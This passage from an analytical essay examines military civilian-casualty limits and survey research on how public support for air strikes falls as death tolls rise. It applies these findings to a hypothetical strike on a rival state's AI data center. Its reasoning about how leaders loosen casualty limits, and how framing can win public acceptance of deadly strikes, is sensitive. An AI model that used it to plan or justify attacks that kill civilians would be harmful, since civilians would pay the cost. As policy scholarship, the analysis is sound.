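A limit on each strike does not limit the total. An officer who approves a hundred strikes, each expected to kill 20 civilians, accepts 2,000 expected deaths without needing higher approval. The daily limit of 500 would have allowed only 25 such strikes a day, but it lasted two days. Israeli officials described the limit as a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law of war scholar at the US Military Academy at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might instead have read it as a quota to fill.

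Decisions on strikes that would endanger more than 20 civilians went to a more senior level, as they did in the American system. Four Israeli officers said that senior generals, and sometimes politicians, occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that would endanger more than 100 civilians. Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier.

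Two Israeli strikes illustrate the change. In 2014 the military struck the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, after two warning calls to neighbours and a small warning projectile on the roof, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it struck a house he was visiting, without warning, and killed him and 20 of his relatives, according to his brother.

The order that raised the limit also made warning projectiles optional and greatly widened the list of people whom officers could target. The military fired nearly 30,000 munitions in seven weeks. It often estimated the number of people in a building from phone use in the surrounding neighbourhood, so a strike approved as within the limit could kill far more than 20 civilians. Nobody has separated the effect of the higher limit from that of these other factors, and I doubt the public data would allow it.

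The Israeli military denied the allegations, according to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*. It acknowledged to the Times that the rules had changed, but said its forces had consistently used means and methods that "adhere to the rules of law". It called the war unprecedented, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the fighters hiding among civilians and the tunnels under Gaza. A senior officer said the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

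### The near-certainty standard

In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced a stricter rule for drone strikes outside declared war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty that they had identified the target correctly and that the strike would not kill or injure any civilian.

Obama's standard of near certainty that no civilians will be harmed restricts the chance of harming anyone, whereas a limit of zero restricts the expected number of deaths. His speech gave no percentage, but if near certainty meant 95%, a strike with a 1% chance of killing a hundred civilians would pass and a strike sure to kill one would fail, although both have one expected death. The standard is therefore better at preventing frequent small harms than rare disasters, which is perhaps why Obama also demanded near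 certainty about the target's identity.

The 371 strikes in Pakistan before Obama's speech killed between 416 and 953 civilians, and the next 42 killed between zero and six, according to Bureau of Investigative Journalism data that Bennett-Jones reported. Deaths had already been falling for two years before the speech.

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, estimated how much of the fall was due to the policy. They used the same Bureau's data for 2002 to 2019, taking the midpoint of its high and low estimates. Officials they interviewed said the administration had begun applying the standard 18 to 30 months before the speech, so the paper dates the change to July 2011. They fitted one line to monthly civilian deaths before that date and another to deaths after it, and measured the gap between the lines at that date. This method, called a regression discontinuity in time,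 assumes that without the new standard, deaths would have continued along the earlier line.

They estimate that the standard cut civilian deaths by about 12 a month, or about two per strike, and prevented 320 deaths in all. They found no similar change in the number of strikes or in militant deaths, which suggests that fewer drone strikes alone don't explain the drop in civilian deaths.

The estimate is uncertain. With the most cautious calculation of uncertainty, a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if nothing had changed. Using 48 months of data on each side of July 2011 instead of 22 lowered the estimate to 8.5 deaths a month and raised that probability to 14%. The July 2011 cutoff was also chosen partly by searching the casualty data for a break, which makes a test at that date too likely to find a jump. A March 2011 strike that killed dozens of people at a tribal meeting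 in Datta Khel probably pulled the pre-cutoff trend line upwards. The study had no comparison group because Afghanistan, the only plausible candidate, lacked suitable data.

Their own totals suggest that the fall was more gradual than a single jump. The middle row is the difference between their figures for the two cut-off dates.

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths (midpoint) | Deaths per strike |
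|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After the speech | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

(These strikes add up to 430, although the text of the study gives its sample as 351.)

A steady fall in civilian deaths could reflect officials applying the rule more and more strictly, but it could also reflect better equipment. An article in War on the Rocks attributes more precise strikes to more capable Reaper drones, more analysts and better training, though it says that near certainty was needed as well. The estimate of 320 deaths prevented attributes the whole fall to the standard, because it is based on the assumption that later strikes would otherwise have killed as many civilians as earlier ones. The standard probably did save lives in Pakistan, since officials who must be nearly certain will wait for a target to leave a crowded house, but the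 number saved is unknown.

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko claims that protecting civilians from counterterrorism drone strikes involved no trade-off with security. The 2021 study doesn't measure security, and it acknowledges that protecting civilians often puts a country's own soldiers at greater risk. It gives the example of General Stanley McChrystal's award for "courageous restraint" in Afghanistan, which spared civilians but led to more American casualties. The trade-off may have been small in Pakistan, where there were few American soldiers to put at risk.

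When the United States began bombing Islamic State, the White House said that the near-certainty standard did not apply in Iraq and Syria, Dilanian (2014) reports in *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria*. The standard had been public for sixteen months. Obama had written it for places outside war zones, so he had not broken it, but the government decides which places those are. The Department of War (2026) notes in its latest casualty report to Congress that American doctrine does not define "a declared theater of active armed conflict".

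### American policy from 2022 to the war with Iran

After the Kabul strike and press investigations of other deaths, the Pentagon began to build a civilian-harm staff rather than rely on commanders' care alone. Its action plan of August 2022 set out 133 tasks under 11 objectives, to be finished by the end of September 2025. The plan put civilian-harm specialists in the regional commands, created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them, and provided for "red teams" to challenge planned strikes in case the planners had the wrong target. The red teams addressed misidentification, which a casualty limit can't do. Garlasco told The Intercept (2022) that the plan would be the first department-wide standard for civilian harm in American military history.

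The Pentagon followed with a 52-page instruction in December 2023, partly in response to reviews of a 2019 strike in Baghouz and the battle for Raqqa, according to Military Times' *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*. The Joint Chiefs issued their own instruction in July 2024. The DoW Office of Inspector General found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four.

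That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing the center or cutting it drastically. The Army also wanted to scrap the action plan and the 2023 instruction. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the center. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but cuts were already under way. One command said it had largely got rid of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025, and the Army stopped its red-team training. During 2025 the center shrank from 40 people to nine and Central Command's team from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. At a hearing in May 2026, Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.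 The Joint Staff maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties.

No numerical casualty limit appears to be public for the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement", according to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*. More than a dozen current and former security officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the Trump administration had lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Most spoke anonymously, and they described the administration's general approach, not the written orders for Iran. If they are right, the administration made the same two changes that Israel made on 7 October 2023.

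Staff cuts can matter as much as rules. American intelligence knew that the building in Minab had become a school, but the information never reached the people who planned the strike, defense officials told a magazine in an article reposted by RecentlyHeard. It is uncertain whether the staff who were cut would have passed it on. In May the commander of the Iran campaign said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the database the Pentagon had stopped funding could have helped. The Pentagon has counted 153 civilians killed by its operations in 2025, excluding anyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

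### How firmly written limits bind

Written limits seem to restrain junior officers fairly well but hardly restrain the leaders who set them. Gersten asked for permission to exceed the limit, even in the middle of the night. But leaders choose the limit by weighing the same advantages and disadvantages as for a single strike. If a target becomes more valuable to them, or a threat more frightening, they will accept more civilian deaths and can raise the limit to match. Israel did this within hours, then took four weeks to halve the limit for one class of target. Casualty limits are therefore weakest in a crisis, when leaders most want to strike.

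Laws and institutions change more slowly, at least formally. Congress has not repealed the law requiring the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, so the center still exists, with nine people. But that law could not make anyone fill the posts, so the Pentagon needed only weeks to start dismantling the programme, most of which had taken three years to build.

Publicity may protect a casualty limit better than a statute does. Obama had publicly announced the near-certainty standard, so when he exempted strikes in Iraq and Syria from it, reporters asked about the exemption and the White House had to explain it within days of the first strikes on Syria. By contrast, the press did not report the Israeli order of 7 October 2023 for more than fourteen months.

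## How public support changes with the number of civilians killed

Leaders can raise casualty limits almost at will, so restraint lasts only if they have a reason to keep the limits low. In a democracy, fear of voters might be that reason. Voters' anger is part of r, the extra reaction per expected death, in the rule for when a state strikes.

Ordinary polls are a poor guide to how public support changes with the number of civilians killed. The political scientist Richard Eichenberg collected polls in which support for war was about ten percentage points lower when the question mentioned civilian casualties. Christopher Gelpi and colleagues found that support for a military action was 17 points lower among people asked about it "if it resulted in 2,000 civilian deaths" than among people asked about the action alone. Johns and Davies describe both results in *Civilian Casualties and Public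 Support for Military Action* (2019), and object that such questions give an argument against war to people who may have had no firm view.

### How a survey experiment works

In the simplest survey experiments, each person reads only one version of a story about, say, a planned air strike, and doesn't see that other versions give a different death toll. Because a computer assigns the versions at random, each group has, on average, the same share of pacifists, veterans and people in a bad mood. If the groups answer differently, the cause is either the number of deaths or chance:

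effect = average support in the 3,000-deaths group − average support in the 100-deaths group

Statisticians estimate the role of chance from the size of the groups and the spread of the answers. An effect of −0.27 with a standard error of 0.09 is three standard errors from zero, so chance alone would rarely produce it.

The method measures the effect of reading a casualty figure, including whatever readers infer from it. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, warn that experiments may overstate how much drones raise support for war, because a leader's choice of weapon depends on the conflict, so people can infer something about the conflict from the weapon. Death tolls probably cause the same problem. Someone who reads that a strike will kill 3,000 people may picture a huge raid on a city and object partly to its size.

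### Four experiments in the United States and Britain

Johns and Davies questioned 2,072 Americans and more than 2,600 Britons in early 2010. The Americans came from a panel recruited at random and the Britons from YouGov's panel of volunteers. In three of the four experiments, people rated their support from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly support), and in the other they rated how justified a strike was. The results are average ratings, so they don't show what percentage of people changed sides. A fall of 0.3 points is 5% of the support scale's range.

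The first story was about air strikes on factories in an unnamed country's secret nuclear weapons programme. Some people read an expert's estimate that the strikes would kill about 100 civilians, others read an estimate of 3,000, and the rest read no estimate. Compared with no estimate, the estimate of 3,000 deaths lowered support by 0.27 points in the United States and 0.22 in Britain. The estimate of 100 deaths lowered it by 0.16 in the United States, a borderline statistically significant effect, and by a negligible 0.06 in Britain.

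The second scenario was the bombing of the Iranian nuclear plant at Bushehr, with 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 expected civilian deaths. Support was only 0.36 points lower in the United States and 0.52 points lower in Britain with 50,000 expected deaths than with 50.

Only Britons took part in the third and fourth experiments. In the third, they read a newspaper report of a British air strike in the Middle East that had already killed either 10 or 100 civilians, and rated how justified it was. The higher toll lowered the rating by 0.33. In the fourth, participants received an official estimate of between 5 and 5,000 deaths from a British intervention. Half were told the dead would be British troops, and half were told they would be foreign civilians.

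Much of what the researchers expected to matter did not. People reacted no less strongly to deaths in a Muslim country than in a Christian one, or in a dictatorship than in a democracy. Whether the intervention was meant to stop human rights abuses or protect oil supplies also made no difference, although people were less willing to support the humanitarian one to begin with. Describing the dead as "innocent people", many of them women and children, made no clear difference. Photographs of a victim had no clear effect on whether people thought the strike was justified, but the photographs and the victim's identity had some effect on how uncomfortable people felt about it. The number of deaths had no significant effect on discomfort.

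In the first experiment, telling Americans that the target country was mainly Muslim raised their support for bombing it by 0.39 points. An expected toll of 3,000 deaths lowered support by less than that.

### Choosing between two strikes

Newer studies tend to show people two attacks at once. Dill and Schubiger (2021), in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, asked 3,000 Americans to imagine that US troops had invaded a country called Esor, whose government sheltered terrorists. A third of them read that the terrorists were about to attack the United States, a third that they posed no threat, and a third read neither. Everyone then chose one attack from each of five pairs, and one strategy for the whole war from each of five other pairs. The details of each attack varied at random: the target, how much its destruction would help win the war, how many civilians would die, and how much those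 civilians helped Esor's war effort.

When made to choose between attacks, respondents were 31 percentage points less likely to choose one expected to kill 2,000 to 2,200 civilians than one expected to kill 0 to 2. This gap is not directly comparable to the far smaller effects Johns and Davies found, because a forced choice exaggerates mild preferences. If everyone slightly preferred the less deadly of two otherwise identical attacks, everyone would choose it, even if they all supported both. The result is therefore more relevant to a planner choosing how to strike than to a leader deciding whether to strike.

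Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) used the same method in *Too brutal for war*, asking 1,046 Americans to judge strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a war with Japan. They described the death toll as "some", "many" or "a massive amount" instead of giving numbers, partly because governments and news media rarely know the exact toll in advance, and partly for fear that precise figures would numb people. The toll affected support more than anything else they varied, including the weapon and whether the strike had a 95% or a 65% chance of success. Respondents favoured the less deadly strikes even when they were less likely to work, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* However, the question said only that the attack would kill "people", and some respondents may not have thought of munitions workers as civilians.

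In this experiment, people also preferred a cyberattack to conventional bombing when both would kill the same number of people and were equally likely to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to try sabotaging a data center with malicious code before bombing it. Such sabotage would presumably meet less public resistance than a bomb, even if it killed as many people.

In *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (2015), James Igoe Walsh argues that precise weapons make people less tolerant of civilian deaths because they lead people to expect strikes that spare civilians. For one of his two experiments, according to Lawfare, he recruited 1,248 Americans online and gave each a made-up news story. One group read about drone strikes that would probably succeed and would kill no American soldiers or civilians. Walsh wrote in a guest post for The American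 Prospect that he changed one of these details for each of the other groups, and that support was highest in the first group.

### The results side by side

The changes for Johns and Davies are in points on the 0 to 6 support scale, except in the third experiment, where they are in points on the scale for how justified the strike was. The changes for Dill and Schubiger are in percentage points, for the chance that people choose an option.

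| Study | Sample | Civilian deaths compared | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and Davies, strike on weapons factories | 2,053 Americans, 2,620 Britons | No estimate and 100 | US −0.16, Britain −0.06 |
| | | No estimate and 3,000 | US −0.27, Britain −0.22 |
| Johns and Davies, strike on Bushehr | 2,057 Americans, 2,623 Britons | 50 and 500 | US −0.24, Britain −0.20 |
| | | 50 and 5,000 | US −0.27, Britain −0.29 |
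| | | 50 and 50,000 | US −0.36, Britain −0.52 |
| Johns and Davies, newspaper report | 1,910 Britons | 10 and 100, already dead | −0.33 |
| Johns and Davies, troops or civilians | 2,605 Britons | 5 and 5,000 | About −0.45, from a line fitted to ten tolls |
| Walsh | 1,248 Americans | None and some | Lower |
| Dill and Schubiger, single attacks | 3,000 Americans | 0–2 and 2,000–2,200 | −31 |
| Dill and Schubiger, war strategies | The same people | 3,000 and 3,000,000 | About −20 |
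| Allison and colleagues | 1,046 Americans | "Some" to "a massive amount" | Lower, and the largest effect in the study |

Every study found that support fell as civilian deaths rose. The size of the drop is less certain, because most of the Bushehr figures have a margin of error of about ±0.2.

### The first deaths and the later ones

Above 50 civilian deaths, the first few hundred additional deaths reduce public support more than the tens of thousands that follow. Americans' support for bombing Bushehr fell by 0.24 points when the toll rose from 50 to 500, and by only another 0.12 when it rose from 500 to 50,000.

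A simple formula fits the Bushehr results about as well as their margins of error allow:

support at D deaths = support at 50 deaths − k × log₁₀(D/50)

Support falls by k points with each tenfold increase in deaths, however many additional deaths that is. In the Bushehr experiment, k is about 0.12 for Americans and 0.17 for Britons, and it is about 0.15 in the line fitted to the fourth experiment. Johns and Davies think the pattern is closer to an S-shaped curve, in which people sort death tolls into low, medium and unacceptably high. The margins of error are too wide to distinguish this curve from a steady slope.

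This matters for remote siting because people seem to respond more to the ratio between two death tolls than to the difference. In the earlier hypothetical case, moving a target cuts expected deaths from 500 to 20. If the formula held down to a single death, with k at 0.15, a strike would reduce support by about 0.40 points at the old site and 0.20 at the new one, compared with a strike that killed one person. The move would prevent 96% of the deaths but only about half of the loss of support.

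The evidence conflicts below 50 deaths. In the fourth experiment, British support barely moved until the civilian toll passed about 100, which suggests that people regard a certain number of deaths as unavoidable in any war. The British reaction to 100 deaths in the first experiment is consistent with this. If so, reducing expected deaths from 500 to 20 would prevent the entire loss of public support, and moving a data center from a village to a desert would make no difference, because the public would have accepted a strike on the village as well.

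But the newspaper experiment found a drop of 0.33 between 10 and 100 deaths, about twice what the formula predicts. Unlike in the other experiments, the civilians were already dead, the report told the story of one of them, and participants were asked whether the strike was justified. Any of these differences could explain the steeper fall, and the design doesn't separate their effects.

Dill and Schubiger come closest to testing the tolls expected at a remote site, because one of their tolls was 0 to 2 and the next was 20 to 22. Their article graphs the effect of this step but gives no figure for it. If each death reduced support by the same amount, the first 20 would account for about 0.3 points of the 31-point drop. If each tenfold increase in deaths reduced support by the same amount, they would account for about 12 points, counting 0 to 2 as a single death. Dill and Schubiger have put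 their data in a public archive, so someone could calculate the effect for their sample fairly quickly.

Zero may also be a special case, if some people object to any civilian death. In a YouGov survey described in OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don’t support airstrikes that kill civilians* (2019), almost two-thirds of Americans agreed that the United States should not use air strikes "if it means killing innocent civilians", which, taken literally, rules out any strike that would kill even one. Yet in a 2015 Pew poll, 58% of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists, although 80% were at least somewhat concerned that such strikes endanger civilians. Many people evidently agree with the rule but don't apply it when asked about a particular policy.

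*What I don’t know can hurt you* (2024) gives better evidence about very small numbers of deaths. In its five experiments, 2,204 people judged whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target when the bomb would also kill one bystander. Few approved when the bystander was an innocent civilian, and more than twice as many approved when nobody knew who the bystander was. So a single death can matter a lot to people if the victim is clearly innocent. The public might see the security guards and technicians at an isolated data center as more like the unidentified bystander, especially if the attacker calls it a military site.

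None of these experiments compares a stated toll of zero with one of one or five. Walsh compares no deaths with an unspecified number, Johns and Davies never state a zero, and Dill and Schubiger group zero with one and two in their lowest toll. These studies therefore don't show whether a strike expected to kill five night-shift workers reduces support for a leader noticeably more than one expected to kill nobody. In Johns and Davies' results, the changes in support are small anyway. Even the 0.40 points at the old site is less than 7% of the scale.

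### Why the average hides the voters who matter

People differ widely in how many civilian deaths they accept. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) measured this in six studies in Israel and the United States. Most of the studies described a war of self-defence in which one side prepares to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area, and asked participants for the largest number of unintended civilian deaths that would be morally acceptable. Each answer was in effect that person's break-even number, D*. People on the right consistently gave higher numbers than people on the left, whether the enemy was real or invented. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the difference came mainly from how much people cared about harm to individuals, and that telling people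 what their political allies thought did not change their answers.

The American survey on air strikes found an even wider gap. Only 26% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 primaries agreed that the United States should avoid strikes that kill civilians. A president mostly fears losing the voters who might still support him, so a Republican president may face much less pressure than the national average suggests. These Trump voters were 12% more likely to oppose such strikes when they read that military leaders opposed them, but only 4% more likely when they read that human rights organisations did. Objections from generals might therefore restrain such a president more than the death toll itself.

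### Soldiers' lives and the chance of success

Civilian deaths reduce public support less than the deaths of a country's own soldiers, but the size of the difference depends on how it is measured. In Dill and Schubiger's experiment on war strategies, 3 million dead civilians in Esor reduced support about as much as 20,000 dead American troops. Relative to the lowest tolls in the experiment, that is roughly 150 extra civilian deaths for each extra soldier killed.

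This ratio is misleading if people respond to proportional increases in deaths. The military toll had risen a hundredfold, from 200 to 20,000, and the civilian toll a thousandfold, from 3,000 to 3 million. Each tenfold increase reduced support by about 10 percentage points for American military deaths and about 7 for civilian deaths. The British experiment with troops and civilians gave a similar result. Support fell by 0.09 points for each step up the list of tolls when the dead were British troops and by about 0.05 when they were foreign civilians, though the difference is only weakly significant. At 5 or 10 deaths, people reacted no differently to soldiers than to civilians. In both sets of figures, a tenfold increase in military deaths reduced support by roughly one and a half to two times as much as a tenfold increase in civilian deaths.

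Military deaths may matter little in a decision to bomb a distant building. Dill and Schubiger left them out of their single-attack scenarios because air attacks planned in advance put few American soldiers at risk. Civilian deaths are then the main human loss the public hears about, at least until the other side retaliates.

Military success raises support by about as much as civilian deaths lower it. Johns and Davies told some people that bombing Bushehr would delay Iran's nuclear programme by ten years and others that the delay would be one year. The longer delay added 0.17 points to support in the United States and 0.27 in Britain, roughly offsetting the drop when deaths rose from 50 to 500. In Dill and Schubiger's study, an attack that was crucial to victory was 20 percentage points more popular than one that made no significant contribution. The effect of civilian deaths was larger,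 at 31 points, but the comparison depends on how extreme the researchers made each detail.

Johns and Davies, however, found that a higher toll lowered support by about the same amount whether the strike would delay Iran's programme by one year or ten, and Dill and Schubiger found no clear sign that a more valuable target made people more tolerant of deaths. This fits the rule for when a state strikes, in which pB and λD are separate terms. Roblin's dissertation did find some interaction between the two, according to Inkstick's summary. Across six survey experiments, people still cared about civilians when a strike was effective, but effectiveness moderated their reactions. A leader who convinces the public that a rival's AI project threatens the nation's survival raises B, and could probably win support for a deadly strike without persuading anyone that the dead don't matter.

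### Hypothetical strikes and real ones

People in a survey may exaggerate their concern about imaginary deaths because it seems the decent answer and has no consequences for them. This matters less in experiments where each person reads only one version. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from another's. It would inflate the effect only if people exaggerated more at higher tolls. This bias is more likely in choice experiments, because people see both tolls and may feel uncomfortable choosing the deadlier attack.

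In February 1991 American aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. In one poll 92% of Americans had heard about the bombing, yet support for the war did not fall noticeably. This gives the sceptics good evidence against a large public reaction, but little evidence about the small one that the experiments predict. In those experiments, going from 50 deaths to 500 lowers support by about 4% of the scale, and a typical poll of a thousand people could easily miss a shift of that size.

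A more serious problem is that people may not learn the death toll. Johns and Davies studied coverage of the Iraq war in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 2003 to 2011. The newspapers mentioned civilian deaths somewhat less often than military ones and in less detail, and they often gave disputed figures or none. People in the experiments responded to the number of deaths, so reports without a number should affect them less. Johns and Davies therefore describe their results as the potential for casualty aversion. Actual aversion could be much weaker after a strike on a remote data center, which reporters would struggle to reach. Satellite images would show a burnt-out hall but not how many people had been inside.

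Experiments could also understate the reaction, because participants read one paragraph, whereas a real massacre can stay in the news for weeks while politicians argue about it. Roblin found that support falls as deaths go from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. A casualty estimate written before a strike proves that the deaths were foreseeable, so the same death toll could do more political damage if the estimate leaked.

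Civilian deaths can also raise public support for involvement in a war when another country does the killing. *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement* (Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin, 2024) combined four experiments with a survey that followed 2,020 Americans through part of the war in Ukraine. Reports that an ally's civilians were being killed made Americans more willing to send military, economic and diplomatic help, apparently because they felt empathy for the victims. Reports about an adversary's civilians had no such effect. The effect may fade, since the share of people in the survey who named civilian casualties as the aspect of the war they heard about most fell from about 29% to 18% over six rounds.

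So if a state bombed a data center in an American ally's city, its own public might turn slightly against the strike, provided the government let people find out how many died. The attacker could not censor American news, and the American public would probably become more willing to arm the ally.

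## When publics accept many civilian deaths

Johns and Davies mostly asked people about a strike without comparing it to an alternative. Americans have accepted far more civilian deaths in experiments where the alternative to the strike was the death of many American soldiers.

### Hiroshima again, in Iran

Most Americans remember President Harry Truman's choice in 1945 as one between dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities and launching an invasion that would kill many American soldiers. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), political scientists Scott Sagan of Stanford and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth moved this choice to a fictional modern war. They presented it to a representative sample of Americans in July 2015, according to Stanford News (2017).

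In one survey experiment, participants read a story in which Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. After more than 10,000 American service members have died, the president must choose between a ground offensive, which would probably kill another 20,000 of them, and bombing a major Iranian city. One group read that a nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 civilians there, another that a nuclear bomb would kill 2 million, and a third that conventional bombing would kill 100,000.

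Sagan and Valentino asked people which option they preferred, and whether they would support the president's decision to bomb even if they preferred the invasion. The results below come from War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, a later summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and a 2017 Harvard Crimson report on a talk by Sagan.

| Bombing of the Iranian city | Preferred it to the invasion | Would support the president's decision |
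|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | 56% | About 60% |
| Nuclear, 2 million civilians killed | Under half | Almost 60% |
| Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% | At least 59% |

Someone who cared only about the death toll and valued Iranian and American lives equally would choose the invasion over either nuclear strike. To prefer the smaller strike based on deaths alone, a person would have to value one American soldier's life above the lives of five Iranian civilians, and to prefer the larger strike, above the lives of a hundred. Since 56% chose the smaller strike and fewer than half chose the larger, the typical respondent would value one soldier's life at somewhere between five and a hundred Iranian civilian lives.

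When the death toll was twenty times higher, fewer people preferred the bombing, but about as many would support the president. Sagan told a Harvard audience that the difference in support was statistically insignificant. This weakens the case for relying on voters to restrain a leader, because a president who has already decided to bomb needs voters only to tolerate the decision.

Some people evidently supported the nuclear strike for reasons beyond saving soldiers' lives. In another version, the United States could also end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, stay on as a spiritual figure without political power and promising not to prosecute him. This deal would have saved the 20,000 soldiers and the 100,000 civilians, but only 41.1% chose it, while 40.3% still preferred the strike.

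American support for the atomic bombing of Japan has fallen since the war. In November 1945, 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both bombs and another 22.7% wished Truman had quickly used many more. By 2015 those shares were 28.5% and 2.9%. But people judging Hiroshima seventy years later have no American soldiers to save, so retrospective polls are probably a worse guide to public opinion in a future war than answers about the hypothetical war with Iran.

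### The dispute over forced choice

Carpenter and Montgomery repeated a key question from the Iran study in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and concluded that a majority of Americans would probably oppose such an attack in real life. The original respondents had to choose between killing civilians and losing soldiers. When people could answer in their own words, most rejected both and suggested negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets, according to UMass Amherst, Charli Carpenter's university. Over 80% agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. People who held this view were less likely to approve of bombing the city, as were people first asked to think about law and ethics.

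The survey may also have changed what people believed. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020), in *Breaking Bad?*, report that inviting Americans to state a preference about war crimes worsened their understanding of their country's obligations in war. People who read the Iran story first were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than people who answered the legal question first. Telling people the results of earlier surveys could also raise support for war crimes, so publicising the 56% might do the same.

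In their reply, Sagan and Valentino stood by the original finding. They had claimed only that Americans' commitment to protecting civilians is shallow "when provoked, and in conditions where saving U.S. soldiers is at stake", and they called the level of support "deeply troubling". Both teams said they wanted to know how to strengthen the norm.

The papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. In Sagan and Valentino's own experiment, the share preferring the smaller nuclear strike had already fallen from 56% to 40.3% when they added the deal with Khamenei as a third option. In a real crisis, politicians describe the options to the public. A president who wants to bomb will present something close to the original forced choice, and the opposition will talk about negotiation and the Geneva Conventions. Public support would depend partly on whom people hear first and whom they trust.

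The critics' evidence is less reassuring about a strike on a data center than about a strike on a city. One alternative people suggested in their own words was bombing military targets, and an attacker would surely call a rival's AI project a military target.

### Saving soldiers

Sagan and Valentino kept the number of soldiers at risk fixed at 20,000, but Paul Slovic and colleagues varied it in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Slovic, a psychologist, has long studied why people feel little more about a million deaths than about a thousand. In autumn 2024, his team gave 2,957 American adults the Iran story with different numbers of expected American deaths if the ground war continued. In most versions, the nuclear strike would prevent all further American deaths.

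When the story didn't mention any expected American deaths, only 13.8% of respondents preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 14.8% preferred the one that would kill 2 million. With 40,000 American soldiers at risk, support rose to 50% for the first strike and 35.9% for the second. Concern for American soldiers accounts for most of the support for bombing in this experiment, but not all of it. With 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth still preferred the bomb, even though it would kill at least 1,000 civilians for each soldier saved.

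Across all versions, 31.6% preferred the smaller strike and 27.6% the larger one, a drop of only four percentage points for a strike that would kill twenty times as many people. The gap was wider when many soldiers were at risk, perhaps because people compared the two death tolls directly. One respondent thought that killing 100,000 foreigners to save 40,000 Americans was "ok" but would not accept killing 2 million.

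These levels are lower than in 2015, when 56% preferred the smaller strike with only 20,000 soldiers at risk. The drop may not mean Americans have become more protective of foreign civilians, because Slovic's team recruited paid volunteers online, with nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, whereas the 2015 sample was representative. The Slovic study's comparisons between groups are therefore more trustworthy than its overall level of support.

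Publics also differ in how strongly they favour protecting their own soldiers ("force protection") over sparing foreign civilians. In *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) ran survey experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel and found that Israelis were significantly more likely to put soldiers first. They tested self-interest, nationalism and beliefs about whether soldiers have consented to risk their lives, and found that the last two explained differences between individuals. Israelis were more nationalistic, and more of them thought that soldiers had not consented, which makes sense in a country with conscription. American and British soldiers are volunteers, so it is easier to argue that they accepted the danger and the civilians did not.

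The conflict between protecting soldiers and sparing civilians is sharpest in urgent strikes to help soldiers under fire, which Dill and colleagues say are much more likely to kill civilians than planned air operations. A raid on a data center would almost certainly be planned, and the conflict would arise only if the attacker sent commandos.

### Punishment and blame

Some people support a deadly strike because they want the enemy to suffer. In the 2015 study, several respondents justified the bombing by pointing to Iranians who had supposedly celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001. One wrote "Kill the cockroaches". These respondents blamed the city's residents for what their government had done in the study's scenario, or for something unrelated years earlier. Iranians were easy to blame because Iran was already unpopular. In a 2013 Gallup poll, nine in ten Americans viewed it unfavourably,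 and it was the least liked country on a list that included China and North Korea.

Slovic's team measured the desire to punish with eight questions, including whether people supported the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. Those who gave at least five punitive answers were almost five times as likely to support the nuclear strikes as those who gave at most one. Among the most punitive, more than 40% would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers.

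The team also argues that punitiveness explains most of the difference between the parties. Overall, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats preferred the smaller strike, but among highly punitive people the figures were 46.9% and 46.7%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the punitiveness questions also covered gun rights, abortion, the southern border and Confederate monuments, on which the parties already disagree. Democrats who score high on this index hold several Republican positions, so it isn't surprising that they answer like Republicans on bombing.

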